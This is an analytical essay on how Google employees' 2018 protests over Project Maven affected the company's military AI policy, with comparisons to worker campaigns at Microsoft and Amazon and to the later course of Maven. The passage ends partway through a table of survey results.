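# Assessments of how Google employee activism shaped military and surveillance AI policy

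## The Google protests of 2018 and the decisions that followed

Between 2018 and 2024, Google employees campaigned against the company's work for armed forces and state surveillance. Their first target was Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone footage and other intelligence. A later target was Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Arguments about what the activism achieved mostly focus on 2018 because Google made concessions that year. It decided to let its Maven contract lapse, published rules against building AI for weapons, and stayed out of the bidding for a far larger Pentagon contract. People still disagree about why Google made those decisions and how much the decisions changed outside the company.

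### What Google supplied to Project Maven

American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to use software to find vehicles and other objects in it. Conger and Cameron first made Google's part public in March 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that the system could detect up to 38 categories of objects and let the military follow individuals from place to place. The military had reportedly been using the system against the Islamic State since December 2017.

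Google described its role as limited. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". If Google provided nothing more, the Pentagon could have kept using the same software without its help, which Gizmodo (2018) pointed out was a difficulty for the protesters.

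Leaked documents suggest that Google was building something closer to a custom product. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google was a subcontractor to a firm called ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, wrote in September 2017 that the company would get $15 million over 18 months, and that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept read the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. An internal timeline mentions 50 members of the Google team and a visit to an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers were working on detecting, classifying and, to some extent, tracking objects,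 and on the user interface. They were also considering how to handle harder uses.

Outsiders cannot say how far they got. The Intercept (2019) reported that when a reporter requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages on Google's work and withheld all of them. Google's claim that its work had no lethal purpose therefore remains untested.

### The campaign inside the company

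Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing of the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it. Then one of them wrote an unauthorised post about it on the company's internal social network, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees. Several senior engineers had already raised objections internally. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the project to staff and told them it was worth only $9 million. In June she admitted in an internal note that this figure was wrong.

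The opponents wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that he cancel Maven and adopt a public, enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* (Hsu) quotes their warning that military surveillance work could "irreparably damage Google’s brand and its ability to compete for talent". The warning hinted at leverage, the ability of workers to harm an employer that refuses their demands.

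Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 names on 4 April, dozens of them senior engineers. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in May. On 21 June, Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) put the number above 4,000, or roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, and Kowitt's final figure is nearly 5,000. This is a small share of the workforce, and Google later told Kowitt that its activists were a vocal minority who did not represent employees at large.

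About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens", but the lower figure is better founded because Gizmodo's reporters had spoken to several of those leaving. Some of those who resigned thought people, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to killing. Some wanted no military work of any kind, and others complained mainly that executives had stopped listening. Among those who stayed, organisers made sure a question about Maven came up at the weekly all-staff meeting, and a few employees refused to interview job candidates.

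A quieter protest had begun before most of this. Early in 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature called an "air gap", which keeps one customer's data and computing on hardware physically separate from other customers'. Agencies that handle secrets want this separation. Amazon and Microsoft already held the certificates needed to store classified government data, but Google did not. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, responded by postponing the feature; another said that the group had managed to reduce its scope. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the larger protests.

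The nine engineers were withholding work that Google needed in order to sell to the military, which put more direct pressure on the company than signing a letter. But Bloomberg noted that the feature was not very hard to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. If so, the engineers' power came less from having rare skills than from their managers' reluctance to overrule respected colleagues while the rest of the company watched.

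### What Google decided

At first Google held its position. In April, Greene told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2018), she said that the 18-month deal ran out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on". This was less than the letter had asked for, because Google did not cancel the contract and planned to keep working on Maven for another nine months. The following week, Greene wrote in a statement carried by GeekWire that "Google Cloud honors its contracts".

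Greene gave her staff a reason. According to three people who attended the meeting, she said that the backlash had been bad for the company, as Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) relates. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, likewise described a company hoping to head off a rebellion. Pichai told it differently later that year. "We don’t run the company by referendum," he said at a conference, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually worked on building AI. The two accounts are closer than they look, given how many senior engineers had signed the letter. Where they do conflict, Greene's seems the more credible. She was conceding something awkward on the day of the decision, whereas Pichai had every reason not to look like a chief executive who gives in to petitions.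 (Greene, admittedly, had a reason to placate her staff.)

On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles. He set out seven objectives, among them social benefit, safety and accountability to people, and then named four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
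2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Tools that collect or exploit information for surveillance, where that surveillance breaches "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a companion post, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that Google would pass up certain types of government contract but otherwise do everything it could to support the military.

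These pledges are narrower than the policy the staff had demanded. A ban on "warfare technology" would plausibly cover intelligence and logistics systems, while the rule on weapons depends on a system's main purpose. That rule may not even have excluded Maven. If Maven is software that labels vehicles for a human analyst, as Google described it, causing injury is not its principal purpose. But as the protesters described it, the software directly facilitates injury whenever the analyst then calls in a strike. The surveillance pledge has a similar gap, because it permits any surveillance that meets international norms without specifying which ones. Kelleher raised both problems on the day the Principles appeared, and noted that the United States was rewriting many such norms at the time.

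Google also reserved interpretation of the rules for its own internal review teams. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) studied 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against particular contracts. They treat the Principles as a case in which protest led managers to formalise ethics review. They argue that such reviews can improve accountability but, without wider changes in the organisation, leave the question of independent oversight unresolved.

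The letter alone does not explain the Principles. In March, weeks before the letter became public, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was already working on "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning. The internal dispute had started by then, so staff pressure may well have prompted that work too.

The third decision concerned JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google had seen JEDI and Maven as connected. In a September 2017 email, Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. In a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, the company said it withdrew because it could not be sure the contract would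 fit its AI Principles and because parts of the work required government certifications it lacked. It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, and said it would have bid for portions of the contract if several companies could have shared it.

JEDI is therefore weaker evidence of the protests' influence than Maven is. Google lacked the right certificates, and rivals believed the Pentagon had tilted the competition towards Amazon, so the company had ordinary commercial reasons to stay away and may have preferred to give a principled one. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found the timing unexplained. She also reported critics asking why the same principles had not stopped Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was then developing for China. The nine engineers' refusal to build the air gap, one of the things Google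 needed for certification, may have helped keep the company out of JEDI independently of the Principles. But Google was already well behind Amazon and Microsoft, and might have fallen short even if the nine had built it.

In 2019, with the Maven contract about to expire, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated in an email obtained by The Intercept that Google would not renew it. But he said that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud service to support some of it. The arrangement covered "basic compute service", in effect rented processing power, and excluded Google's specialised AI products. Google's internal ethics review had approved it, and the company had worked with the Defense Department on the handover.

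This is defensible under the wording of the Principles. Google had said it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building custom ones, and rented servers are about as general-purpose as a tool can be. But employees who had wanted Google out of the drone programme had only partly got what they wanted, because the programme still used some of Google's servers after its engineers had left.

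### Four places to look for an effect

Whether the protests worked depends on what they are supposed to have changed. They could have changed one contract, such as Google's contract for Maven; Google's rules for future contracts; the rules of other companies, whose managers saw what had happened at Google; or what armies and police forces actually use. Success in one does not guarantee success in the next. Google could drop Maven while the Pentagon bought the same capability elsewhere, or adopt a rule that no competitor copied.

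There is a good case that the protests affected the contract, because staff objected in large numbers and the executive responsible cited the backlash when she ended the work. The case that they shaped Google's own rules is fairly good, though the company wrote those rules more loosely than its employees had asked. The protests' effects on other companies and the military are much harder to establish, because that requires estimating what each would have done if nobody at Google had protested.

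One view is that the protests set limits that other companies then followed, making it a norm to refuse certain military and surveillance work. Another is that the work went to other companies. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* made a similar prediction at the time, saying that Google's exit was unlikely to hold back autonomous weapons. A third is that Google's workers had real leverage in 2018 but have since lost it. The company removed its weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" despite an open letter from hundreds of staff (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, *Fortune*, 2026).

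## The view that the protests set limits other companies followed

The Google protests created a norm if managers at other companies came to see certain military and surveillance work as off limits and turned some of it down for that reason. A victory at Google alone does not show this, because employees elsewhere must also have been able to stop such work, or managers must have avoided it because they expected trouble. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made a careful case that employees could block projects like these. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious places to test his claim, because employees at both made similar demands within a year.

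### Employees as veto players

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applies the political scientist George Tsebelis's idea of a veto player to autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets on their own. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, like an upper house that must approve every bill. When Belfield wrote, few American AI organisations, and especially few prominent ones, were developing such weapons for the government. The government and managers at several organisations wanted to change that, and they seem to have thought the decision was theirs alone. But the engineers and researchers who would do the work were a third player, and a significant group of them would not agree.

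On this account, a veto is harder to overcome when there are more players, when their aims differ widely, and when each player is united. Belfield thought AI researchers and engineers were fairly united, and that their aims were far from the government's. He judged that their activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" the relationship between the US military and American technology companies, especially Google. His paper appeared in February 2020, so he was describing a pause of less than two years.

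His most persuasive example is a threat against KAIST, a South Korean university. In April 2018, 50 signatories said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons, though it may never have meant to. The threat was still real, because a university needs other researchers to work with it.

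Companies are harder to block. Belfield defines a group's consent as given or refused by majority, and no majority of Google's staff ever refused. About 5 per cent signed the Maven letter. Signing carries risks, so there were surely more opponents than signatures. Belfield supposes that many employees, "perhaps most", did not want such collaboration, but he cites no survey of their views on it. Google's managers chose to treat a minority's consent as necessary when they gave way to it, and managers at another company could choose differently.

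A veto can also only preserve the status quo. Belfield's argument started from an industry that mostly did not build autonomous weapons. But Microsoft had supplied the US military for years, so employees who wanted it to stop had to change what the company was already doing.

### How far protest spread

Employee protest did spread. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied 25 AI cases from their archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers. The four from before 2018 all concerned pay and conditions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The other 21 date from April 2018 or later and include letters against military, police and immigration contracts. In October 2018 a group of Microsoft employees aligned themselves with "those who took action at Google, Salesforce, and Amazon".

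The surge may partly reflect how Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found their cases. They searched English-language news, so they mostly missed actions that reporters did not cover. After Maven, reporters also had good reason to look for more protests. About 84 per cent of the actions took place in the United States, Canada, Europe or online, and 58 per cent took place at seven American companies. Members of the public contributed about 5 per cent of the entries, which corrects the bias only slightly. The list of 25 omits even a prominent case, the letter that hundreds of Amazon employees signed in 2018 against selling face recognition to police.

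An objection that a manager quietly accepts in a meeting leaves even less of a record. Cihon, Schuett and Baum write in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) that colleagues at AI companies tell them such objections are common. If a norm did take hold, some of its successes may be quiet objections like these, which nobody has counted.

A list of protests cannot show whether managers changed their minds, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also offer a model of where this would have to happen. They divide the handling of a suspected harm into three steps:

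1. Identification. A worker notices the harm in the course of the job, or an ethics specialist finds it in an audit.
2. The governance decision. Managers decide what to do about it, perhaps after consulting the ethics specialists.
3. The response. If everyone broadly agrees, the company applies a remedy. If not, workers may leak information or organise.

Workers have the most influence at the beginning and end of this process, while managers usually control the decision in between. Conflict is most likely when the harm comes from a profitable product, although managers may still act if they think the damage to the company's reputation would cost more than acting. If a norm exists, we would expect managers at this middle step to turn down contracts they would once have accepted.

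### Microsoft and the Army's headsets

Microsoft's managers faced that decision twice in five months. In October 2018, the month Google withdrew from JEDI, an unspecified number of Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid for the same contract. They objected that the contract would make the military more lethal. Microsoft did not abandon its bid, according to Cihon, Schuett and Baum, and its president, Brad Smith, replied by setting out the company's policy on military contracts. In a blog post that year, which CNN Business (2019) quoted, Smith promised to keep supporting the Defense Department and said Microsoft would help employees who objected to a project move to another part of the business.

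Microsoft employees tried again in February 2019, this time opposing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset for soldiers based on the company's HoloLens. The Army had awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract for it the previous November. In a letter that Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reproduces in full, the employees wrote that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had never developed weapons until IVAS, whose purpose was "to help people kill". They demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop all weapons development and publish a policy saying so. They also wanted an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy, which was more than Google had conceded, since Google's reviewers were its own staff.

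The writers also explained why Smith's offer of a transfer did not help them. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing that it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play games. They learned of its military use only after they had done the work. This is a serious problem for the veto argument, because engineers can refuse to build a new feature, as nine of Google's did with the air gap, but they cannot take back a finished product when their employer finds a new customer for it.

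The letter had more than 50 backers at first, all anonymous. Within days it had over 100, and then over 250 by the organisers' count in Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan put the number at 290, out of more than 130,000 employees. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, rejected the demand three days after the letter became public. He told CNN Business that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions "that we have elected in democracies", and that the question was "not about 50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people". A hundred thousand people would have been a clear majority of Microsoft's staff, so Nadella was denying employees a veto even on Belfield's strict definition. He was also proposing a rival norm, that a responsible company does not refuse its technology to elected governments.

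In March 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production contract worth nearly $22 billion, O'Brien (2021) reported in *Microsoft wins $22 billion deal making headsets for U.S. Army*. The programme then failed on technical grounds. According to Roque (2021), the Army discovered the month after the award that the headsets needed several hardware and software fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers did not want to use. It adds that the Army bought 10,000 headsets in 2022 and 2023, and that these early versions reportedly gave soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Nearly 10,000 headsets are to go into storage, Defence Industry Europe reported.

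Microsoft asked in February 2025 to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and the Army agreed that April. According to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again. Its successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still a prototype. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) describes Rangers testing Anduril's first headsets in the summer of 2026. The company will next deliver 170 prototypes of a new design, and a production award could come in fiscal 2028. Anduril developed the glasses for the first version with Meta and Oakley, so another consumer technology company has joined the kind of work that Microsoft's employees opposed.

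Microsoft eventually left IVAS, but it kept the contract for six years after its employees asked it to cancel. The faults and the soldiers' complaints are enough to explain why the programme collapsed.

### Amazon and police face recognition

Amazon is a better case for the view, because it eventually did part of what its employees had asked. The company sold police the face recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis service. Hundreds of employees signed the 2018 letter demanding that these sales stop, but management continued them, according to Cihon, Schuett and Baum. In the same year, about 6,000 Amazon employees, more than ever signed the Maven letter, asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, and they also failed.

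Outsiders were pressing Amazon over Rekognition at the same time. Two researchers, at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already published work on racial and gender bias in such systems. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots (Fortune, 2020). In March 2019, 45 researchers called on Amazon to stop selling the software to law enforcement. Shareholders proposed a ban on sales to government agencies in 2019 and an independent study in 2020. Amazon tried to block the vote, but the financial regulator stopped it. Both resolutions failed. The ACLU described its campaign as unsuccessful.

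In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. In June, IBM said it would stop selling face recognition. Days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft stopped supplying face recognition to police soon after.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum think that several pressures built on one another. Research gave campaigners evidence, campaigners and the press publicized the problem, and the street protests shifted public opinion. IBM's exit then gave its competitors an example to follow, or perhaps made them fear for their own reputations. In their summary of who influenced management, they name workers and the media for Maven. For face recognition they name researchers, nonprofits and the media, but not workers. Leaving workers out may be a little harsh, since an Associated Press report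 carried by WHDH lists the companies' own workers among those who wanted the sales to stop. Employees probably helped keep attention on the issue, but their letter was two years old by June 2020, and the mass protests and IBM's decision were what had changed since then.

A wider comparison supports this reading. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the institution behind it, and found that the outcome depends on several factors together, including how tangible the harm is, whether different groups join forces, and whether the institution has a workable alternative. The harm described in the IVAS letter was not very tangible. Its signatories warned about what a prototype might do on a future battlefield, whereas the ACLU could point to 28 misidentified members of Congress.

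Pi and colleagues also found that success is often partial or reversible, and Amazon's concession was initially limited to a year, which the company said it hoped would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs differ* reports that in June 2024 Amazon executives still maintained that they were keeping to it. Charles Forrest, a former employee, disputes this and alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the United Kingdom, which the company denies.

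The pause is narrow, even if Amazon has kept it. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covered federal agencies such as the FBI, a spokesperson described a moratorium on "police departments’ use" of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. That description does not mention federal agencies. In October 2025 Biometric Update reported that Amazon's cloud division was also promoting other companies' surveillance tools to police, including face-tracking software from Veritone.

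### Imitation or shared pressure

If other companies were copying Google, they should have limited their military work, because Google had partly given up such work. But eight months after Google published its AI Principles, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused to follow Google's example. Microsoft did restrict an Israeli military unit's use of its services in 2025, but by then Google had removed its own pledges and was no longer setting an example.

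IBM was the first of the companies to pull back from police face recognition. In an interview, Microsoft's president acknowledged the steps that IBM and Amazon had taken. Google was hardly the model, because 1,650 of its employees were petitioning it that month to stop selling technology to police. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted so close together that they may well have influenced one another. But as Cihon, Schuett and Baum point out, all three faced the same protests, and each might have made the same decision alone.

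In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees emailed the company's leaders, asking them to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, Microsoft ignored this demand but soon banned the use of its face recognition software. Microsoft thus made the same concession as its competitors instead of the one its employees had requested.

The trend of publishing AI principles began before Google joined it. Researchers agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017, more than a year before the public learned of Google's part in Maven, and Belfield notes that over a dozen sets from other groups followed. A company that issued rules after 2018 may have been following this trend rather than copying Google.

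Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe worker campaigns at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and only those at Google won anything. The Google campaigns concerned Maven, the censored search engine Dragonfly, and sexual harassment, the subject of the 2018 walkout. The three researchers acknowledge choosing their cases partly for convenience, so the pattern proves little on its own. But it fits the idea that Google's managers were unusually ready to give way to their staff, and it is hard to reconcile with a limit that the whole industry had accepted.

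The protests may instead have influenced the Pentagon, which was the customer. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended a set in 2019. The timing fits a response to the Maven protests, but the evidence for a link is thin. Belfield says only that the process of developing the proposed principles "may achieve an accommodation between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon", which is a guess about their effect and does not explain why the Pentagon wanted them. Showing that the protests were the reason would require evidence from the people who commissioned or drafted the principles.

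If Maven was the reason the Pentagon changed its rules to make military work easier to accept, the protests would have given companies less reason to turn that work down, which is quite different from what the protesters wanted. In Belfield's terms, principles that reassured engineers would bring the players' wishes closer together and so weaken the veto.

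## The view that the military work went to other companies

Project Maven continued without Google. The Pentagon kept funding it, other companies kept supplying it, and every branch of the US military now uses software that came out of it. Some observers conclude that the protests only changed which companies did the work. Kraus (2026), for example, writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the outrage did not keep Google's algorithms out of Afghanistan and that Microsoft and Amazon gladly stepped in.

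Other companies' willingness to work on Maven is easy to show, but it doesn't establish that the protests made no difference. That would also require showing that the replacements were about as quick and as good as Google would have been, which is much harder.

### Maven after Google

Most of what outsiders know about this period comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) Kraus was reviewing. Because the Pentagon keeps even the programme's budget secret, Manson relied on hundreds of interviews. For a year she spoke every Friday to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven from 2017 until late 2021. Kraus wonders whether some of Manson's sources gave her a curated account, but they also told her about many failures, which makes the book more believable.

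Cukor had badly wanted to work with Google. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor saw the company as "the global A team". He tried its research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success before turning to the cloud division, which was looking for customers. He hoped Google would supply algorithms to detect objects in drone video and a map display, like a military Google Earth, to show operators what the algorithms had found.

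The Pentagon kept using the algorithms after the protests. According to Kraus, they supported operations in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team then had another company maintain them so it could keep using them. This was probably the handover that Kent Walker described in his email that year. But in early 2020 Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. The Pentagon had now lost the company maintaining the algorithms twice in about a year, so replacing Google did not go smoothly.

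The display work went to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software Cukor had used in Afghanistan. When Google decided to leave, he rang one of Palantir's engineers and flew out to make his pitch. The company hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. It then spent six months building a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor probably always expected Palantir to win. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denies. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses today.

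Maven also saved Palantir's military business. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson writes that the company was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract. If so, the protests by Google's employees may have unintentionally helped build up a supplier far keener on military work than Google was.

The programme then grew, and in 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting. Kraus reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to give the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. More than fifty companies now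 contribute to the platform.

Amazon and Microsoft are among Maven's suppliers, and procurement records give some idea of Microsoft's role. Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, identifies several Maven contracts held by ECS Federal, the firm through which Google had worked. Poulson's longer study of government contracts, *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing* (2022), lists Microsoft as a subcontractor on two of them. Microsoft's share was $19.2 million on one, starting in July 2019, and $12.4 million on the other, starting in October 2020.

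Microsoft's work looks like a direct replacement for Google's, but it may not have been one. Microsoft's first subcontract began four months after Google's contract was due to expire, and it was worth more than the $15 million Google had expected over 18 months. But according to Kraus, Cukor had enlisted both companies when Maven was new. The ECS contract that began in 2018 also covered face recognition, radar images and captured enemy material, so Microsoft may have been doing work that Google never did. These records can't be used to compare the two companies' work because, as Poulson told Marketplace, they do not mention Google at all.

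### The charge that refusing cost lives

Some of Maven's supporters make nearly the opposite complaint. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if nothing had delayed the effort to put AI on military drone feeds, and that he blamed Google's resistance for the delay.

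The charge that the protests led to deaths by delaying Maven is hard to reconcile with the claim that they changed nothing. A delay of years would mean the protests greatly affected what the military could do, and there was no delay to blame for the deaths if other companies replaced Google without loss.

The charge holds only if Google's exit delayed Maven long enough to matter in 2021. But Maven had serious problems unrelated to the protests. On its first deployment, in Somalia, the detections flickered on and off and the special operators disconnected the software. They later found some use for it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix that it was "still extremely shonky for years after that". In 2018 Maven was running at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and many of its intended users still did not want it. The drone crew over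 Kabul might well have been working without Maven even if Google had stayed.

The charge also assumes that the software would have prevented the mistake. During one raid an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom all the human analysts had missed, so such software could plausibly have alerted a crew to bystanders. But detecting a person doesn't establish whether that person is an enemy, and a crew that has already decided it is looking at enemies may treat anyone else the software detects as another target.

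Even if AI would have prevented this strike, one strike is not enough to judge by. More efficient targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk, and Kraus considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear. A Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don’t really specify how". Kraus replies, fairly, that AI can save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss, but this does not show how many people died because of a delay.

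When Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in October 2021, frustrated at how slowly the Pentagon was adopting AI, he publicly blamed the Google workers who had refused to work on Maven. Poulson points out that Chaillan did not blame the companies whose legal challenges had obstructed the Pentagon's cloud contracts. The Pentagon awarded one of these contracts, JEDI, to Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled it in July 2021, after Amazon and Oracle had contested the competition. Chaillan had said that waiting for JEDI probably delayed many programmes by two years. He gave no such estimate for the protests, so his own evidence shows more measurable delay from the companies' dispute over the contract than from the workers' refusal.

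### What the contract totals leave out

Poulson, who analyses data for Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit staffed by technology workers, estimated the value of the US government contracts awarded to the three big cloud companies between 2018 and 2022. Microsoft received $13.5 billion, Amazon $10.2 billion and Google's parent, Alphabet, $4.3 billion. The anthropologist Roberto González has since given the same figures. Over 98 per cent of the money came from military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. These totals are consistent with the view that Google's rivals took the work it turned down, but they do not prove it.

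The totals for Amazon and Microsoft in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) are speculative, because a federal contract usually has a ceiling and the government may spend far less. The paper explains that JEDI had a ceiling of $10 billion but guaranteed the winner only $1 million. Poulson therefore had to guess the value of the largest contracts. About half of Amazon's total comes from one National Security Agency contract, which he valued midway between Amazon's bid of $482 million and the $10 billion ceiling. Microsoft's total includes $5 billion for IVAS, although the Army had committed only $397 million at the time.

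Alphabet's total rests almost entirely on two assumptions. It includes $2 billion from an intelligence contract that the CIA had valued only at "tens of billions", which Poulson put at $10 billion and divided equally among five companies. Another $2.25 billion is a quarter of the value of JEDI's successor, which the Pentagon had not yet awarded. Together, these amounts make up all but about $10 million of the American figure.

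Even exact figures would not show whether other companies took over Google's work, because they would still combine Maven with ordinary computing and office software, which Google had never promised to stop selling to the military. Microsoft won a $478 million Army order in 2003, and Amazon won a CIA cloud contract worth up to $600 million in 2013, so both would probably have been ahead of Google without any protests. Microsoft's two known Maven subcontracts total $31.6 million, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of its estimated total. To prove that the work went to other companies, we would need to know which tasks Google gave up and who took them over.

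The records are better evidence that the Pentagon had other willing suppliers. Poulson's 2020 study ranked technology companies by their contracts with each agency and found that, among the well-known ones, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be avoiding major military and police work. He concluded that officials had "dramatically overreacted" to Google's refusal. Poulson is a critic of such contracting, so he had no obvious reason to play down resistance to it.

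Companies' willingness to do military work depends partly on money. In *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, Olney (2019) argued that Maven was too small a contract to be worth the bad publicity, and that Google would have stayed in the JEDI competition if it had expected to win. Olney, who ran a start-up, thought the Pentagon's slow and complicated purchasing deterred companies more than moral objections did. If she is right, protests can push a company out of marginal work but not out of lucrative work. Her account of Maven is a little too simple, since Google's sales staff seem to have hoped the contract would grow much larger. But it explains why a petition might succeed at one company while another gladly takes the work.

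### Whether the protesters spoke for their profession

Replacing Google would have been harder if most engineers elsewhere had shared its employees' objections. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Breaking Defense, for *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$*, that there was "a real variety of opinion" in Silicon Valley about military work. Three surveys from the years just after the protests give a rough idea of how opinion divided.

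*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed software engineers in 2021, and CSET later compared RAND's results with its own.

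| Survey | Date | Responses | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 524 | 17% | 59% supported Google's exit from Maven and 9% opposed it |
| Aiken and colleagues | Spring 2020 | 160 | 4% | 38% felt positive about Pentagon-funded AI work, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative |
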